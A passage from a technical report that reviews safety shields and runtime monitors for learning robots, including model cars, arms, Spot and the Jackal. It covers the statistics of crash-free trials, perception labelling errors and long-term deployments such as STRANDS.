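Evans and colleagues report no crashes, and they plot the interventions but give no total. The network received a penalty of 1 for each intervention, so the sum over 20 steps could range from −20, when the supervisor intervened every time, to 0. This sum started low and had improved markedly after about 400 steps. The network began with random settings and the supervisor had to act often, which answers one of the doubts about the robot arms. They did no physical training run without the supervisor, though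 a network with random settings would probably have crashed.

After training, the researchers removed the supervisor and compared the network with one trained in simulation. On the training track, the car drove 61.6 m per lap with the supervised network, compared with 65.7 m with the simulation-trained one, and finished three seconds sooner. Training on the real car under supervision therefore improved the network's driving but did not necessarily make it safe. In separate simulated tests, networks trained with the supervisor finished 95 per cent of laps on one track without it, compared with 70 per cent for conventionally trained networks.

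The physical run shows that a safe set computed on a 2.5 cm grid can work on a real car at moderate speed, even with a model that leaves out disturbances. At 2 m/s and ten decisions a second, the car crosses eight cells between checks. The run does not show how close the car came to the edge of the safe set or how often its motion differed from the prediction by more than a cell.

### Error bounds fitted to a real car

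Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) explicitly accounted for disturbances on the same kind of car in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*. Their system, which they call a safety shield, is a reachability filter with no automaton or grid of positions. It computes where the car could go in the next two seconds under all permitted commands at once, and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. The calculation covers the time between decisions as well as the decision points, so a corner clipped between decisions can't go undetected.

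The researchers recorded data from the real car and looked for error bounds wide enough to explain all of it. They allowed the car's acceleration to differ from the model by up to 0.007 m/s² and its turning rate by up to 0.013 radians a second. The bounds for the measured position reach about 6 cm, assuming the printed unit, metres per second, is a mistake for metres. Evans and colleagues used the same localization method, and an error of 6 cm would span more than two of their grid cells. Their grid may therefore have been finer than the accuracy of the car's position estimate.

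Bounds fitted to data are much better than guessed bounds. Kochdumper and colleagues write that they fitted theirs to ensure that the model encloses all possible behaviours of the real car, but recorded data can establish only that it encloses what the car did during the recordings. The bounds are also very tight, and wheel slip on a wet patch would probably exceed them.

In the physical test, the team trained a network in simulation on four similar maps, without the filter, and then ran it on the car with the filter off and on. The car crashed into an obstacle when the filter was off, but drove around it and reached the goal when the filter was on. This is the comparison missing from the arm experiments, but the article shows one path for each condition and does not give the number of runs.

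The car's commanded speed was at most 0.5 m/s. Solving the optimization problem took 0.14 seconds on average on the car's own computer, during which a car at that speed moves 7 cm. At 3 m/s it would move 42 cm. The researchers describe a standard remedy in which the car predicts where it will be when the calculation ends and starts the safety analysis from there. This keeps the guarantee but increases the clearance the car needs. A shield computed in advance has an advantage here because the robot only has to look up an answer, but it requires knowing the map beforehand.

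The basic guarantee also ends after two seconds, whereas a guarantee from a safety game has no time limit. To extend it, the researchers suggest requiring every plan to end with the car safely stopped, or adding a backup planner. Neither is difficult for a slow car on a flat floor.

### Other small wheeled robots

A robot can have a formal guarantee without a shield. In *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024) worked with a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot. They started from a simple controller known to reach the goal and let a learning agent depart from it only while the agent's estimate of the remaining penalty kept falling by a minimum amount. The estimate can fall only a limited number of times, after which the simple controller takes over permanently. The agent is therefore at least as likely to reach the goal as the simple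 controller.

In the learning experiments, the agent reached the goal in every episode, whereas a standard learning method did so in at most 30 per cent. The team then reproduced each method's best episode on the real robot, so the hardware runs show selected successes and don't measure reliability. The guarantee also covers only arrival at the goal. The method penalized paths through a hazardous patch but didn't forbid the robot to enter it.

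*Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on model racing cars, lists three approaches to safe learning, all tested on real cars. One verifies the neural network itself, another uses reachability, and the third uses viability kernels. According to the survey, it remains difficult to tell safe actions from unsafe ones accurately when a car drives near its limits.

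None of these wheeled robots ran a shield computed by solving a game against disturbances on a grid. The supervised car used a grid without modeling an opponent, while the filter on the other car accounted for disturbances but was not computed on a grid. The Robotarium test by Krasowski and colleagues relied on a controller checked by repeated simulation. Tests of such a shield on other wheeled robots may exist.

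### Logging where the robot lands

A laboratory can measure how often real motion leaves the predicted cells. At each decision, the robot's software would record the current cell, the action and the cells predicted for the next step. One step later, it would check whether the robot was in one of the predicted cells. A robot that decides ten times a second allows 600 checks a minute, and the ten-minute training run of Evans and colleagues could have provided about 800 without extra driving.

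The log should record two kinds of escape separately. In the first, the robot lands outside the listed cells but still inside the winning region, so the proof has failed for that step but the shield still has a safe action available. In the second, the robot lands outside the winning region, and the shield has no safe action left. A crash count would miss the first kind entirely and often miss the second, as the pedestrian scenario in CARLA showed.

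Detecting escapes requires a position measurement independent of the robot's own estimate, because an error in that estimate could hide an escape or falsely indicate one. A ceiling-mounted motion-capture system could supply this measurement, and comparing it with the robot's estimate would also test the labelling. The team would have to log the age of each reading, because even one reading older than the assumed maximum delay invalidates a shield built for that delay.

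Ordinary driving would mostly test easy cases, so the team should drive the car at the highest speed the shield permits, with full braking and full steering, on a low battery and on a dusty floor. The team does not need to test all 204,800 states of the illustrative model, because on an even floor a car moves the same way whatever its position and heading. Kochdumper and colleagues use this fact to reduce their own calculations. With 8 speeds and 9 steering angles, for example, 72 combinations would cover constant-speed driving, and braking would add more.

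If the robot leaves the predicted cells, the team can enlarge W until it covers the new motions, solve the game again, and repeat the test with fresh data. The size of the new winning region then matters as much as how often the robot leaves the predicted cells. If the robot can still do its job within that region, the grid was a workable model that needed wider margins. If the region contains hardly any moving states, the objection to grids holds for that machine, at least at that speed and cell size.

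## Whether so few trials can support a claimed safety rate

The largest physical tests described so far had a few dozen runs each, and several articles give no count. Some of them still report that the robot was safe in 100 per cent of runs. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate consistent with such a record.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that knowing the result of one does not help to predict another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this luck has a chance of only 5 per cent:

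(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A robot that has completed two runs without failure probably fails much less than 78 per cent of the time, but the two runs alone don't show that. A single failure in 40 trials would raise the bound from 7 to 11 per cent. Krasowski and colleagues used the same formula for the controller they tested on a model. A controller that is safe in only 95 per cent of runs would pass 50 in a row 7.7 per cent of the time, which gives their 92.3 per cent confidence.

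A handful of trials can support the weaker claim that the shield makes a difference. Suppose a car crashes in every run with the shield off and in none with it on. If the shield had no effect, this result would occur by chance 1 time in 2 with one run in each condition, 1 in 6 with two and 1 in 20 with three. Three runs in each condition therefore just meet the conventional 5 per cent standard. Kochdumper and colleagues show one path with the shield on and one with it off for their model car.

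### Counting the runs on Spot

Yang and colleagues do not state how many runs Spot made with Safety Chip. Their two tasks, presumably with one to ten rules and two runs of each combination, would give about 40 runs per system. One published figure does not fit this estimate. The agent with the rules in its prompt was safe in 34 per cent of runs, but 13 safe runs out of 40 would be 32.5 per cent and 14 would be 35 per cent.

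If there were 40 independent runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 7 per cent, so the physical test alone cannot rule out that Spot breaks a rule in one run out of 14. The true rate may well be near zero, but the evidence for that is the monitor's design, not the number of runs.

The runs were not independent, however. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, using probabilities it has computed. Yang and colleagues switched this randomness off so that the model always picked the most probable word, which is sensible for comparing systems. But the second run of a condition then starts from the same request, rules and object states as the first, so the model will nearly always propose the same actions. A repeat can still reveal a mechanical fault, which the team assumed would not occur, but it provides almost no new information about planning.

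Counting each combination of task and rules once gives 20 distinct conditions and a bound of 14 per cent. These conditions are still related, because all ten for each task share the same goal and most of the same rules. For predicting how Safety Chip would do on a new task, the sample size is closer to two, and the bound is 78 per cent.

Statisticians deal with cases in between by calculating an effective number of trials,

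n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 20 runs per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the 40 runs count as about 14, and the bound is about 20 per cent. Nobody can calculate ρ from runs that all succeeded, so the honest answer for Spot is a range.

The 35 harmful requests given to the Jackal were seven requests, each worded five ways. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 8 per cent if all 35 count as independent, but 35 per cent if only the seven requests do. Easier scenarios may explain why no attack succeeded on the robot, as Ravichandran and colleagues say, but chance could explain it too. If the true rate were 2.3 per cent, as in simulation, 35 independent attacks would all fail 44 per cent of the time.

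### The physical tests side by side

The table compares the six physical tests that bear most directly on shields and automata.

| Test and robot | What the automaton did | What else enforced safety | Source of the labels | Number and length of physical trials | Interventions | Matching simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Jaco and Baxter arms | Set the training reward and supplied the barrier conditions | Control barrier function | Motion capture and a webcam; inferred positions for sausage and bun | Number not reported | No count known | 30 trials per policy, probably simulated |
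| Manganaris and colleagues: UR5e arm | Supplied the safety condition for each stage | Learned safety network | Apparently a simulated copy of the cabinet | Not reported | Not reported | 16 runs |
| Yang and colleagues: Spot | Checked each proposed action | Check for physically possible actions; Spot's own planner | Stored map and object states from the software | About 40 (inferred), plus 3 with contradictory rules; length not reported | At least 4 in one example run; total not reported | Probably 50 runs for each of two rule sets |
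| Ravichandran and colleagues: Jackal | Checked the finished plan | The language model's own refusals; standard navigation software | The robot's own map, from a depth camera and lidar | 35 harmful requests and 10 harmless tasks; length not reported | Blocked all 35 prepared attacks | 210 attempts per attack method |
| Evans and colleagues: model car | No automaton | Grid of safe states; backup steering controller | Lidar position on a known map | 1 training run of 2 laps, about 800 steps in 10 minutes | Plotted; total not reported | 3 training runs on each of 4 tracks |
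| Kochdumper and colleagues: model car | No automaton | Reachability filter; speed limit of 0.5 m/s | Lidar | 1 path shown with the filter and 1 without; number and length not reported | Not reported | Not reported for this car; 2,000 traffic scenarios with another vehicle |

The count of 50 simulated Spot runs is also an inference, based on the published rates for those tests, which are all multiples of 2 per cent. Only the Jackal test has both a number of trials and a number of interventions, so it is the only one of the six for which a reader can work out how often the safety component failed when the robot needed it.

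### Runs in which the shield has nothing to do

A run in which the shield never intervenes tests only the policy, because a faulty shield that approves every action would have given the same result. A bound on the shield's failure rate must therefore use only the runs in which the policy would have caused harm without the shield.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested their filter in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and recorded no collisions, which gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the collision rate. But without the filter, the same agent collided in just 10 of the scenarios. Only those 10 test whether the filter can prevent a collision, and 10 successes give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the rate at which it fails to do so. The other 1,990 still have some value, because a filter can also cause a collision by making a bad correction.

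The Jackal test contains a similar case. Besides running the prepared attacks, the researchers directly asked the robot to do each harmful thing, and it never did. The language model refused these direct requests even with RoboGuard switched off, so they provide no evidence that RoboGuard works. The prepared attacks do provide evidence, because all of them succeeded without RoboGuard.

A team can make a shield intervene more often by starting with an untrained network, as Evans and colleagues did, or by choosing a difficult setting. Kochdumper and colleagues flew a simulated quadrotor through 100 tunnels full of obstacles, and the filter changed the agent's command in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. *SHIELD* (2025) describes a physical test of this kind with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In some runs a user steered the robot straight at people with a joystick, and a filter based on a control barrier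 function had to keep it away from them. A dozen runs like these would be better evidence about a filter than hundreds in which a careful policy never brings the robot near anyone.

### What simulated runs can add

A team can easily collect the 2,995 failure-free simulated runs needed to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. These runs test the software well, because a mistake in the code that looks up safe actions would probably cause a failure in at least one of them. But they cannot reveal an error that the simulator shares with the shield's model.

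Pranger and Könighofer generate the shield's model from the same grid world in which they then train the agent. Suppose a designer enters a 10 per cent chance of slipping on a tile, but the chance on the real floor is 30 per cent. The shield and the simulator would both use 10 per cent, so even a million simulated runs would not reveal the error.

Large numbers of interventions do not solve this problem. In the treasure-hunting experiment in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, one shield intervened about 9,000 times over the 100 games it played with no delay, far more than reported for any robot test in the table. But the simulated child makes only moves that the game allows for, so those interventions could not show whether a real child would do the same.

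*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) gives an idea of what happens when real conditions replace one such shared assumption. The researchers set their shield's parameters using simulated human drivers, then had 18 people steer against the robot with a keyboard. Only the drivers changed, and the robot and the road were still simulated. The robot was much safer with the shield than without it, but the researchers add that they could ensure safety by choosing more cautious parameters and fitting them to data from real drivers. This suggests that the original settings did not prevent every unsafe run.

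Evans and colleagues measured how the car's driving differed between simulation and reality. On the training track, the network trained under supervision steered by an average of 0.03 radians in simulation and 0.06 on the real car, where the total curvature of its path was two and a half times as great. It completed its laps in both settings, so a count of crashes would not have shown the difference.

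### Testing the assumptions instead of the robot

Supporters of the proof view can reply that these bounds treat the robot as a black box. A proof rules out one class of failure, in which the robot carries out an action proposed by the controller that the model shows to be unsafe. The trials then only have to test whether the proof's assumptions hold.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) claims that its safety filter's guarantee holds in the real world as well as in simulation, "thus bridging the simulation-to-reality gap", because the model works with sets of possible motions. Each action from the learning agent lasts several time steps. At every step, the filter calculates the intended motion followed by a stopping manoeuvre. If the filter cannot verify the result, the robot carries out the last verified stopping manoeuvre. The guarantee holds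 on a real robot only if the sets contain its actual motion, but the robot can test this at every control step.

The training run by Evans and colleagues shows how much this could help. Counted as one crash-free trial, it leaves open a failure rate of up to 95 per cent. If the team had logged all 800 steps and found that the car always stayed within the error margins of a model's predictions, the chance of leaving those margins would be below 0.4 per cent per step, assuming the steps were independent.

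That alone would not improve the bound for a whole run, since a 0.4 per cent chance per step adds up to about 95 per cent over 800 steps. It does help if the shield has enough slack that the car stays in the winning region after one escape and can leave it only after two in a row. If the steps are independent, the chance of two consecutive escapes in an 800-step run is at most about 1.1 per cent. The same 80 seconds of driving would then support a bound of about 1 per cent instead of 95, provided the shield's other assumptions hold.

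The step log, unlike a count of crash-free runs, also remains useful after engineers retrain the network. It describes the car and the floor, so it still applies as long as the new policy uses speeds and steering angles that the log covers.

A team that fits its error margins to recorded data, as Kochdumper and colleagues did, needs a second recording to test them. Suppose a margin equals the largest error in 800 recorded steps, and the car then drives another 800 under the same conditions. The largest error of all 1,600 is equally likely to fall in either half, so there is an even chance that the second run contains an error larger than the margin. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one dataset to propose a larger safe set and another to certify it, and the new shield takes effect only if certification succeeds.

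### Why 800 steps are not 800 trials

All these calculations assumed that steps are independent, but consecutive steps of a moving car are not. They share a battery charge, a set of tyres and often a patch of floor. A car that slips on one step is more likely to slip on the next, and a shield with slack for only one escape cannot handle two slips in a row.

If half of all escapes were immediately followed by another, the chance of two in a row during an 800-step run would rise from about 1 per cent to about 53 per cent, even with the same 0.4 per cent rate per step. The 0.4 per cent bound would also be too low, because the log would contain fewer independent observations than steps. The car in the experiment stopped to learn after every 20 steps, so the log covers 40 stretches of driving. If conditions stay the same throughout a stretch, the log amounts to 40 trials, and the bound on the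 chance that a stretch contains an escape is 7 per cent.

A team can estimate this correlation by checking how well the position error at one step predicts the error a few steps later. It can also spread short drives across different days, parts of the floor and battery charges. Ten one-minute drives would usually be more informative than a single ten-minute drive.

More driving under the same conditions provides no evidence about conditions that never occur during the trials. If the floor is wet in one run out of 1,000, a series of 40 runs has a 96 per cent chance of including no wet floor. With no observations there, the trials put no limit on how often the car would depart from its model on a wet floor. A team could wet the floor deliberately and test the car on it, but it can do this only for hazards it has thought of.

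## Whether results from prepared rooms carry over to unstructured places

Roboticists often use "unstructured" to describe offices, homes and streets, which rarely have a laboratory's even floors, steady light and carefully placed obstacles. The word is vague, but a place can be defined as unstructured for a given robot to the extent that its shield's assumptions are false there.

| What the place contains | Assumption at risk | Example |
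|---|---|---|
| Objects missing from the map | Model coverage | A parcel stands in a corridor that the model treats as free floor |
| People who move unpredictably | Model coverage, safe start | A child runs faster than the game allows, or somebody steps out of a doorway right in front of the robot |
| Changing floors | Model coverage | Polish or rain lengthens the braking distance |
| Changing light | Correct labelling | Low sun dazzles the camera |
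| Facts that sensors must infer | Correct labelling | A glass door may be open or closed |
| Crowds | Timely observation | The vision software needs longer for each image |

The rule can also become inadequate in a new place if it leaves out a hazard the laboratory didn't have, such as a staircase. By this definition, a wet corridor is no problem for a shield whose game allows for enough slip, but the shield may fail in a tidy living room with a glass table if the robot relies on lidar. The physical tests compared so far do little to test these assumptions. RoboGuard's tests went furthest in their choice of setting, using maps of an office park's grounds, but they scored plans, not motion.

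### A sound game with a false fact

Suppose a robot must stop whenever a person is in its path. A camera takes an image, and a detector computes a confidence between 0 and 1 that the image shows a person. The software uses a threshold of 0.5 to set the fact "person ahead" to true or false. The shield then looks up the current state, which includes that fact, in a table and permits the actions listed there.

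When a woman in a dark coat stands in a dim corridor, the detector might report a person with a confidence of only 0.4. The software then sets "person ahead" to false, and the shield looks up the state for an empty corridor, where the table permits full speed. Given that false value, every later component works correctly, and the shield does not intervene. Smaller cells or a wider margin for slip would not help, because neither would correct the value of "person ahead".

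Even a very good detector can miss people often enough to matter in practice. Suppose it misses one person in every 1,000 encounters, encounters are independent, and a robot in a busy building meets 100 people a day. The chance of at least one miss in n encounters is then 1 − 0.999^n, with n rising by 100 each day.

| Period | Encounters | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test | 40 | 4% |
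| One day | 100 | 10% |
| One week | 700 | 50% |
| Thirty days | 3,000 | 95% |

The robot would almost certainly look perfect in the laboratory test, but it would probably fail to detect somebody within its first month at work. Most of these failures would do no harm, because people step aside and a later image may show them clearly, but the shield would contribute nothing to that outcome.

The miss rate per encounter is also hard to derive from the per-image rates usually reported for detectors. Suppose a detector misses people in 10 per cent of images and takes five images before the robot has to brake. If the errors were independent, the detector would miss a person in all five images only once in 100,000 encounters. But if the dark coat causes the error, it will probably do so in all five images, and the miss rate per encounter could be close to 10 per cent. Lowering the threshold to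 0.3 would let the detector recognize the woman in the corridor, but the robot would also stop more often for coat stands.

A designer could add missed detections to the model, as with the slippery floor. In a strict safety game, this would give the environment a move that hides a person from the robot. The environment could use this move at every step, so the robot could never safely enter any place where somebody might be standing. A strict shield can therefore tolerate missed detections only if the model limits them, for instance to two images in a row.

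The alternative is to work with probabilities. In a Markov decision process, each action can lead to several next states, each with a known probability. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe a version for unreliable sensors, in which the controller receives only an observation, which several states can produce. In their example, a robot on a six-cell grid gets the same observation in two of the cells. If it always responds to that observation with the same action, it has no chance of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. A strategy with memory improves its chances by moving east twice before turning south, which makes it more likely that the robot is in the right cell when it turns.

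This kind of caution would suit a robot with an unreliable camera, but it takes a lot of computation. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for rules without a time limit the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, so the available tools calculate upper and lower bounds. The calculation also needs probabilities, such as how often the camera misses an object. A miss rate measured in a bright laboratory would give a precise result that applies to the laboratory rather than to the building where the robot will work.

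### Rules written as reference images

An engineer who wants a rule about a new fact, such as "the gripper is holding the cup", normally needs a new detector for it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that uses reference images instead. A network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. The engineer supplies one or more reference images of the fact, and the fact counts as true whenever the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold. Ordinary temporal operators such as "always" and "until" then combine these facts into rules.

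In one example, the rule is that the robot must not grasp an object. The threshold is 0.409, and over four successive images the distance to the reference grows from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The monitor raises an alert at the fourth image, when the gripper closes on the object.

The monitor's accuracy depends on its distance threshold. One way to set the threshold is to pick the value that best balances missed facts against false ones in a set of labelled runs. For safety, Kapoor and colleagues propose a more cautious method. They take the largest distance at which the fact was true in each labelled run, which is the hardest case to recognize, then sort these values and choose one near the top. With 40 runs and a permitted error of 10 per cent, the threshold would be the 37th smallest value. In a new run, the monitor then has at least a 90 per cent chance of recognizing the fact in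 every image where it is true.

The monitor was tested on a simulated car and on recordings from DROID, a large collection of demonstrations on real robot arms. The table gives the results for four facts. The car figures use the balanced threshold.

| Test | Fact | Reports that were correct | True cases that the monitor reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | At the goal | 87% | 83% |
| Simulated car | Too close to the obstacle | 69% | 94% |
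| Recorded arm | Holding an object | 72% | 75% |
| Recorded arm | Has released the object | 16% | 100% |

The monitor missed 6 per cent of the images in which the car was too close to the obstacle, and almost a third of its reports that the car was too close were false. Its published agreement with the truth is still 96.5 per cent, because the car was rarely close to the obstacle. The other figures imply that it was too close in only about 7 per cent of images, so a monitor that never reported anything would have agreed with the truth about 93 per cent of the time. The cautious threshold raised detection of the goal from 83 to 93 per cent, but detection of the obstacle, which is what matters for safety, fell slightly to 92 per cent.

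For the released object, the monitor had a detection rate of 100 per cent, but only 16 per cent of its reports were correct and agreement was 16 per cent, which means that it reported a release in practically every image. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. They also report that the monitor got the order of grasp and release right in all the test recordings. But they had selected recordings in which a release follows a grasp, and a monitor that reports a release nearly all the time will do so after any grasp.

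In a separate comparison on five longer recordings, the monitor was correct on 94 per cent of images, against 57 per cent for Qwen2-VL, a small general-purpose vision-language model from 2024. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five recordings. The method therefore has promise where scenes look distinct. No robot ran during these tests, and the monitor only raises alerts, so a shield or stop routine would have to act on them.

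The main difficulty in unstructured places is that the 90 per cent guarantee depends on new runs coming from the same conditions as the labelled ones. A different building, a new season or a rearranged kitchen can break that condition, and the guarantee includes no way to detect this.

### A shield for the part of the room in view

Unmapped objects cause a different problem, because computing a shield in advance requires knowing where the obstacles are. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute a shield only for the square area the robot can currently see. This is a fully synthesized shield, made by dividing position and heading into cells, allowing for disturbances, and solving a safety game.

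Obstacles can appear anywhere in the visible square, which on the coarsest grid has 400 cells. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement would require solving 2^400 games. Corsi and colleagues instead solve one game per cell before the robot starts, with a single obstacle in that cell. When the robot sees obstacles in several cells, the software keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit. This can leave dead ends, where each remaining action avoids one obstacle by moving toward another. A further computation removes every state that leads to a dead end.

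The robot has no information about the floor beyond its view, so the shield treats the boundary of the visible square as an obstacle. The robot must therefore always be able to stay inside the area it has already seen. As the robot moves, the square moves with it and the software computes a new shield. Sometimes a newly visible obstacle leaves the new shield with no safe action at the robot's position. The old shield then stays in use and keeps the robot safe inside the old square until a new shield can replace it.

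The fence slows the robot down, as the example of the robot and wall from the beginning of this report shows. That robot can move at 0, 1 or 2 cells a step and change its speed by 1. If it can see two free cells, the fence is always three cells away. At that distance, a robot moving at speed 1 may not accelerate to 2. The fence advances with the robot, so the distance never grows, and the robot has to cross an empty hall at half its top speed. If it can see one cell further, the fence is four cells away and the robot can reach full speed. A robot's safe speed thus depends on how far it can see, even where there is nothing to hit.

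Corsi and colleagues tested their shields only in simulation, on 70 random navigation tasks at each of three cell sizes. The learned controller had access to the whole map, but the shield did not. The shields were safe in all cases, which the researchers call unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction. The robot sometimes got stuck, which they call a known issue in shielding, but they do not measure how much motion the shields prevent.

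The shield would have to update faster on a physical robot. The simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, but updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, even though this was up to five times faster than solving the game from scratch. During a two-second update, a robot moving at top speed would cross most of the distance it can see.

The proof also assumes that obstacles stand still. A person hidden around a corner can walk into the visible square and up to a robot that has already stopped, and no shield can rule out that kind of contact. For use around people, the rule would have to require something the robot can control, such as being at rest whenever contact occurs. Corsi and colleagues leave moving obstacles to future work.

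### An unexpected obstacle and current robot policies

Vision-language-action policies, the learned controllers most likely to end up in homes, still hit things often. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks with obstacles and hands to avoid. A version of π0.5 with extra training on 19,664 safe demonstrations still broke a safety constraint in 52.6 per cent of 900 episodes.

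CarryOn, which Wang and colleagues built in the autumn of 2026, puts a shield between the policy and the arm. A depth camera measures the surfaces in view as a cloud of points. The shield predicts where the gripper and any carried object will be over the next five actions, without using an automaton or solving a game. It allows only the actions before the first one predicted to bring the gripper or object within 6.67 centimetres of an obstacle. If the first of the five actions would bring them that close, the arm retreats a short way up and back, and the camera measures the surfaces again.

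The software has to identify the object that the arm should grasp, the surface under it and the destination, because contact with these is necessary. It treats every other point as an obstacle, including points it can't identify. In an unstructured place, a toy that no detector has ever seen is therefore still something to avoid. The dangerous error is mistaking part of an obstacle for the target, because the software then permits contact with it. Designers of synthesized shields could follow the same principle by treating floor as free only where a sensor has confirmed it.

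Wang and colleagues adapted VLSA, an earlier filter based on a control barrier function, to the benchmark and compared their shield with it. The table gives percentages of episodes.

| Policy | Violations, no filter | Violations, VLSA | Violations, CarryOn | Success without violation, no filter | Success without violation, CarryOn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 71.1 | 49.8 | 22.7 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
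| π0.5 with safety training | 52.6 | 37.7 | 6.1 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4 | 42.0 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 14.8 |
| VLAct | 69.3 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 4.3 | 13.9 |

These reductions are large and hold for four policies, but the safety-trained π0.5 completed hardly any more tasks than before. With the shield on, 68 per cent of its episodes ended with neither a violation nor a success, compared with 22 per cent without it. As intended, the shield mostly turned dangerous failures into harmless ones, but the robot would still fail too often to be useful in a household. The protection was also uneven. On the hardest level of the hand-avoidance tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still had violations in 36.7 per cent of episodes.

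In the physical test, a Franka arm had to move a carrot, using a policy that had learned the task without obstacles. The researchers then added an obstacle. The arm completed the task without touching the obstacle in all 20 runs with the shield and in none of the 20 runs without it. Most of the earlier robot tests lacked this comparison, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Since the policy never succeeded alone, the shield probably had to intervene in most of the 20 shielded runs.

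Twenty runs without a failure put an upper bound of 14 per cent on the failure rate, but only if the runs were independent. The paper does not describe where the obstacle stood or whether its position varied. The test shows that a shield can handle an object that was absent from the policy's training, which is one feature of an unstructured place, but it left out most of the others. The shield predicts the motion of the gripper and its load, but not of the obstacles. Perception took 171 milliseconds on average, during which a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 8.5 centimetres, more than the shield's safety distance.

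CarryOn's planner also keeps a written record of where things are, and Wang and colleagues tested what happens when that record goes out of date. On the real robot, they swapped ingredients hidden under lids after the robot had recorded their locations, and 9 of the 12 subtasks the planner then issued were correct. In simulation, the planner fully corrected its record of a moved object in 153 of 176 trials. In the other 23, a shield that relied on such a record would have had wrong or incomplete information.

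### Robots that worked for weeks

All these tests are short. The model car of Evans and colleagues drove roughly 160 metres in about 80 seconds during its training run. The best comparison here for longer operation is the STRANDS project, which put wheeled robots into a security company's offices in England and a care home in Vienna. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports four deployments totalling 104 days of operation and 116 kilometres of travel. The longest uninterrupted run lasted 28 days. The robots checked fire doors, guided visitors and displayed the menu.

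Their routes came from a method related to shield synthesis. The software turned a map of places and connections into a Markov decision process and learned the probabilities and travel times from each attempt to drive along a connection. It then solved the model for a target location to get a policy that preferred quick and reliable connections. Hawes and colleagues took this method from earlier research on planning with temporal-logic rules. Probabilistic model checkers, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues review, also synthesize strategies from such rules.

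These robots followed synthesized plans. No trained network proposed actions for a shield to block, and a standard navigation package kept the robots away from obstacles. The deployments therefore provide no evidence that a shield works, but they show how long a robot with a synthesized plan can operate among people and what goes wrong.

In the two deployments of 2015, the software attempted 325 recoveries after something pressed the robot's bumper, which suggests nearly three such events a day. Of those attempts, 177 succeeded. The table doesn't record what pressed the bumper, so these are not collision figures. The robots also got stuck on carpet, and only 16 of 263 attempts to free them by driving harder succeeded. Of the seven continuous runs that year, one ended because a decorator switched the robot off, which a safety game would probably not have modelled. Two ended because of bugs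 in the project's own software, and four because of other faults in software or equipment. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands.

The places were also more structured than they sound. The team built a map beforehand, marked areas the robot must not enter and confined it to routes known to be good. The robot corrected its position estimate whenever it returned to its charger. Hawes and colleagues measured how long the system stayed available and how much of the permitted time it spent on tasks, which was 51 per cent in the deployment with the longest run. They did not measure safety, and a robot can run for a month without a breakdown and still have near misses.

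### What controlled and field tests leave out

The carrot experiment is a good argument for controlled tests. With the same policy, arm and task, switching the shield on or off changed the result completely. A field test can't isolate the shield's effect this way. If a robot works in a care home for a month and nobody gets hurt, the reason may be the shield, the navigation software, the low speed or the residents' habit of moving out of the way. Nobody could responsibly switch the shield off among the residents to find out.

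The argument against relying on controlled tests is that they hold fixed the conditions most likely to make a shield fail. A team that runs 20 trials under the same lamps, with the same solid obstacle on the same table, learns a lot about how the shield responds to a correctly perceived obstacle, but nothing about how often perception would fail with a glass vase or at dusk.

Both arguments are right, and they concern different quantities. For labelling errors, the relation between them is simple:

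contact rate per encounter = miss rate × chance of contact after a miss.

Researchers can safely measure how often misses lead to contact by causing misses on purpose in a laboratory. To measure how often misses occur, they have to run the robot in real places, but it can record its misses while another system keeps people safe. If the field study finds one miss in 1,000 encounters and the laboratory tests show that 30 per cent of misses lead to contact, the robot will touch somebody about three times in 10,000 encounters, or roughly once a month at 100 encounters a day.

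### A test in unfamiliar rooms

A more conclusive test would start outside the laboratory but near it. The team would first finish the shield, its thresholds and its error margins, and someone else would then choose 20 rooms that neither the team nor the robot had seen. The robot would use a shield computed by solving a game over the visible area, and would get all its information from its own cameras and lidar. In most runs, a deliberately unsafe controller would drive the robot toward obstacles.

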